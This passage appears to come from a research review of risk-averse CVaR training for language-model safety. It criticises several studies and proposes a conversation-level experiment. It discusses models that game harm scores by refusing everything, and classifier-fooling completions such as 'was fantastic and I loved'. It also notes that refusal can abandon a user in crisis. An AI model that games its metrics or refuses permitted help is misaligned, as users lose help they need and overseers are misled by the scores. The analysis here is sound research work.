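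These losses are small, but the test measured only how well the model predicts a fixed set of positive human reviews. The model's own completions could still make no sense. In one example, the prompt says that a film was awful and its plot stupid, and stops just before a comment on the acting. The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved," and the classifier gives this a good score.

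When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced the tail size α from 0.4 to 0.2, average sentiment rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity worsened from 46.3 to 48.6.

The main results of Liu and colleagues include no measure of helpfulness, and their Safe-RLHF reward contains only the harm score and a KL penalty, so a model could score very well by refusing everything. Their sample prompts are requests that a model should refuse, such as one for a poison to kill the user's boss. With α at 0.2, the model refused and suggested talking to the boss or looking for another job. At 0.8 it also refused, but then said that attempts to make a lethal poison needed professional supervision. The lower setting was clearly better here, but we can't tell from this example how the model would answer an ordinary question about medication.

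*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* has the most informative comparison because it trains for helpfulness and measures it separately. The reward model scored replies from the CVaR, VaR and linear versions as less helpful than those from Safe RLHF, and replies from the other four versions as about as helpful. The same reward model was used in training, so another measure of helpfulness would be valuable.

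The CVaR version had higher average harm than Safe RLHF, but it still achieved about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction relative to supervised fine-tuning. The remaining gap may not matter, because Safe RLHF can lower its average by pushing the scores of safe replies even further below zero, and 97% of the CVaR version's replies were already safe.

None of these three studies reports a refusal rate in its main results. The safety gains are therefore hard to interpret, because a refusal and a careful, useful answer can both receive a low harm score. This distinction may not matter much when the request is harmful, but it could be the most important part of the evaluation when the user is in a crisis.

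### Whether a second judge agrees

Chaudhary and colleagues' main results rely entirely on scores from automatic sentiment and toxicity classifiers. The example about the acting suggests that a human reader would disagree with at least some of these scores.

Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the safety of replies from the Pythia-70M policies from 0 to 10. At α = 0.2 on the Safe-RLHF task, the original model won no comparisons against the conditioned one, and the best of the separately trained policies won 41.5%. A policy trained at exactly 0.2 won 56.4%, so the conditioned model did slightly worse than the specialised one.

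The judge confirmed the large improvement over an untrained model, but it didn't compare the policies trained at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 with each other. The most important claim, that a smaller α produces a safer tail, therefore still depends on the cost model used in training. A win rate also measures how often one model is better, not by how much, so a policy could win 90% of comparisons and still produce the worst reply of all.

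On HarmBench, the CVaR version of RAD beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Each figure varied by about seven points between training runs, so the two models performed about equally. The clear gain in safe replies on BeaverTails didn't carry over convincingly to new requests and a new judge. Either change could explain the weaker result, because the researchers made both at once.

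Power weights did better, with 30.4% wins and 20.7% losses, and each figure varied by less than three points. With the researchers' settings, power weights give the worst 1% of replies only about 3% of the total weight, compared with 10% for CVaR at α = 0.1. So the most convincing result under an independent judge came from a method that emphasizes the tail less. With only three runs, this is weak evidence against CVaR itself, but it suggests trying smooth weights before assuming that a sharp cut-off is best.

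### Tail fractions of 10% and severe rates near 0.1%

Among the results above with published numbers, the smallest tail fraction is 0.1. Severe harm to users is probably much rarer than that. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe potential for distortion in 0.076% of conversations. Even if a scorer ranked all of these conversations as the most harmful, they would make up less than 1% of the tail at α = 0.1 and about 8% at α = 0.01.

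Failure rates in the experiments were much higher than 0.1%. On BeaverTails, 45% of replies were unsafe after supervised fine-tuning, so the worst 10% were all unsafe. Even with the CVaR version of RAD, 3% of replies were unsafe, which left a tail at α = 0.1 with about 30% unsafe replies to learn from. At a failure rate of 0.1%, only 1% of the replies in the tail would be unsafe.

The tests were also too small to measure a rate of 0.1% well. Chaudhary and colleagues drew their worst prompts from a set of 5,000. If each prompt had one completion, that rate would produce about five severe cases. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 replies per prompt. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being severe, only about 6% of prompts would have at least one severe reply. A sample of 64 is also too small to measure the worst 1% of replies to a single prompt, because one reply is already 1.6% of the sample.

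These studies offer some evidence that putting more weight on bad outcomes reduces harm when failures are common, but the same methods may not work when failures are 100 times rarer.

### Why conversations may differ from completions

The tasks reward behaviour that could be harmful in a conversation. On the IMDB task, a cheerful continuation of a gloomy opening scores best. A chatbot trained this way might respond to despair with forced optimism, or to a delusion with enthusiasm. The toxicity tasks penalise insults and hateful language, but a polite reply can still encourage a dangerous plan.

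Refusing to help is a good answer to most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails and HarmBench. But a user who mentions suicide usually needs the assistant to stay in the conversation, ask questions and point to help. A model that has learned that refusal is the safest way to avoid the worst outcomes could score very well on these benchmarks and still respond badly to that user.

A completion also can't show how the model affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks whether their neighbours are sending them coded messages. A neutral reply may look harmless by itself, but if the user takes it as agreement, the next ten turns could go very differently.

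### What a test on conversations would need

An experiment on CVaR and harm to users should answer two questions that these studies leave open. One is whether the tail objective does more than extra training on difficult prompts. The other is whether training on whole conversations does more than training on single replies. The researchers could start five methods from the same model:

| Method | What the comparison tests |
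|---|---|
| Average reward with a limit on average harm | Whether a tail objective improves on the existing approach |
| The same, with extra crisis prompts | Whether difficult prompts explain the gain |
| The same, with steeper severity weights | Whether better scores make a tail objective unnecessary |
| Average reward with a CVaR limit on single replies | Whether a tail objective on replies is enough |
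| Average reward with a CVaR limit on whole conversations | The full proposal |

All five would need the same amount of training and a similar KL divergence from the original model. Otherwise, a method could do better only because it changed the model more. The researchers should also adjust the limits so that average helpfulness is similar before comparing the tails.

The simulated users should react to the assistant's replies. Some should be in crisis from the start, some gradually become distressed, and most have ordinary requests. The test should use a different simulator from training, since a policy may overfit to the one it was trained with. Researchers could check whether the main results hold in real conversations with experienced volunteers, although there would be too few of these conversations to measure rare harm.

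The harm score should cover the full transcript and have several grades of severity. It should also count abandonment as harm when a user needs an answer. People with relevant clinical experience should review the worst conversations from every method without knowing which method produced them. A separate judge should score helpfulness and refusals for each group of users.

Training could use the worst 1% as the tail, with results also reported at 10% and 0.1%. The researchers should report a pooled tail within each user group and, for a smaller set of repeated openings, a separate tail for each opening.

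Such a test would take 235,000 conversations across all five methods, based on the earlier figure of 47,000 per method to detect a halving of a 0.1% rate of severe harm. Researchers should spread these over at least five training runs per method, because results differed between runs in the IMDB experiments. This variation would raise the total further. A smaller first experiment could use a milder harm that occurs in about 2% of conversations, and would need roughly one-twentieth as many conversations.

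The most useful result would be a clear difference between the full proposal and the method with extra crisis prompts. If the two did equally well in their worst conversations, a developer could leave out the CVaR limit and work on collecting better crisis conversations instead. If only the conversation-level method reduced severe harm, the extra resources needed to simulate users would be much easier to justify.
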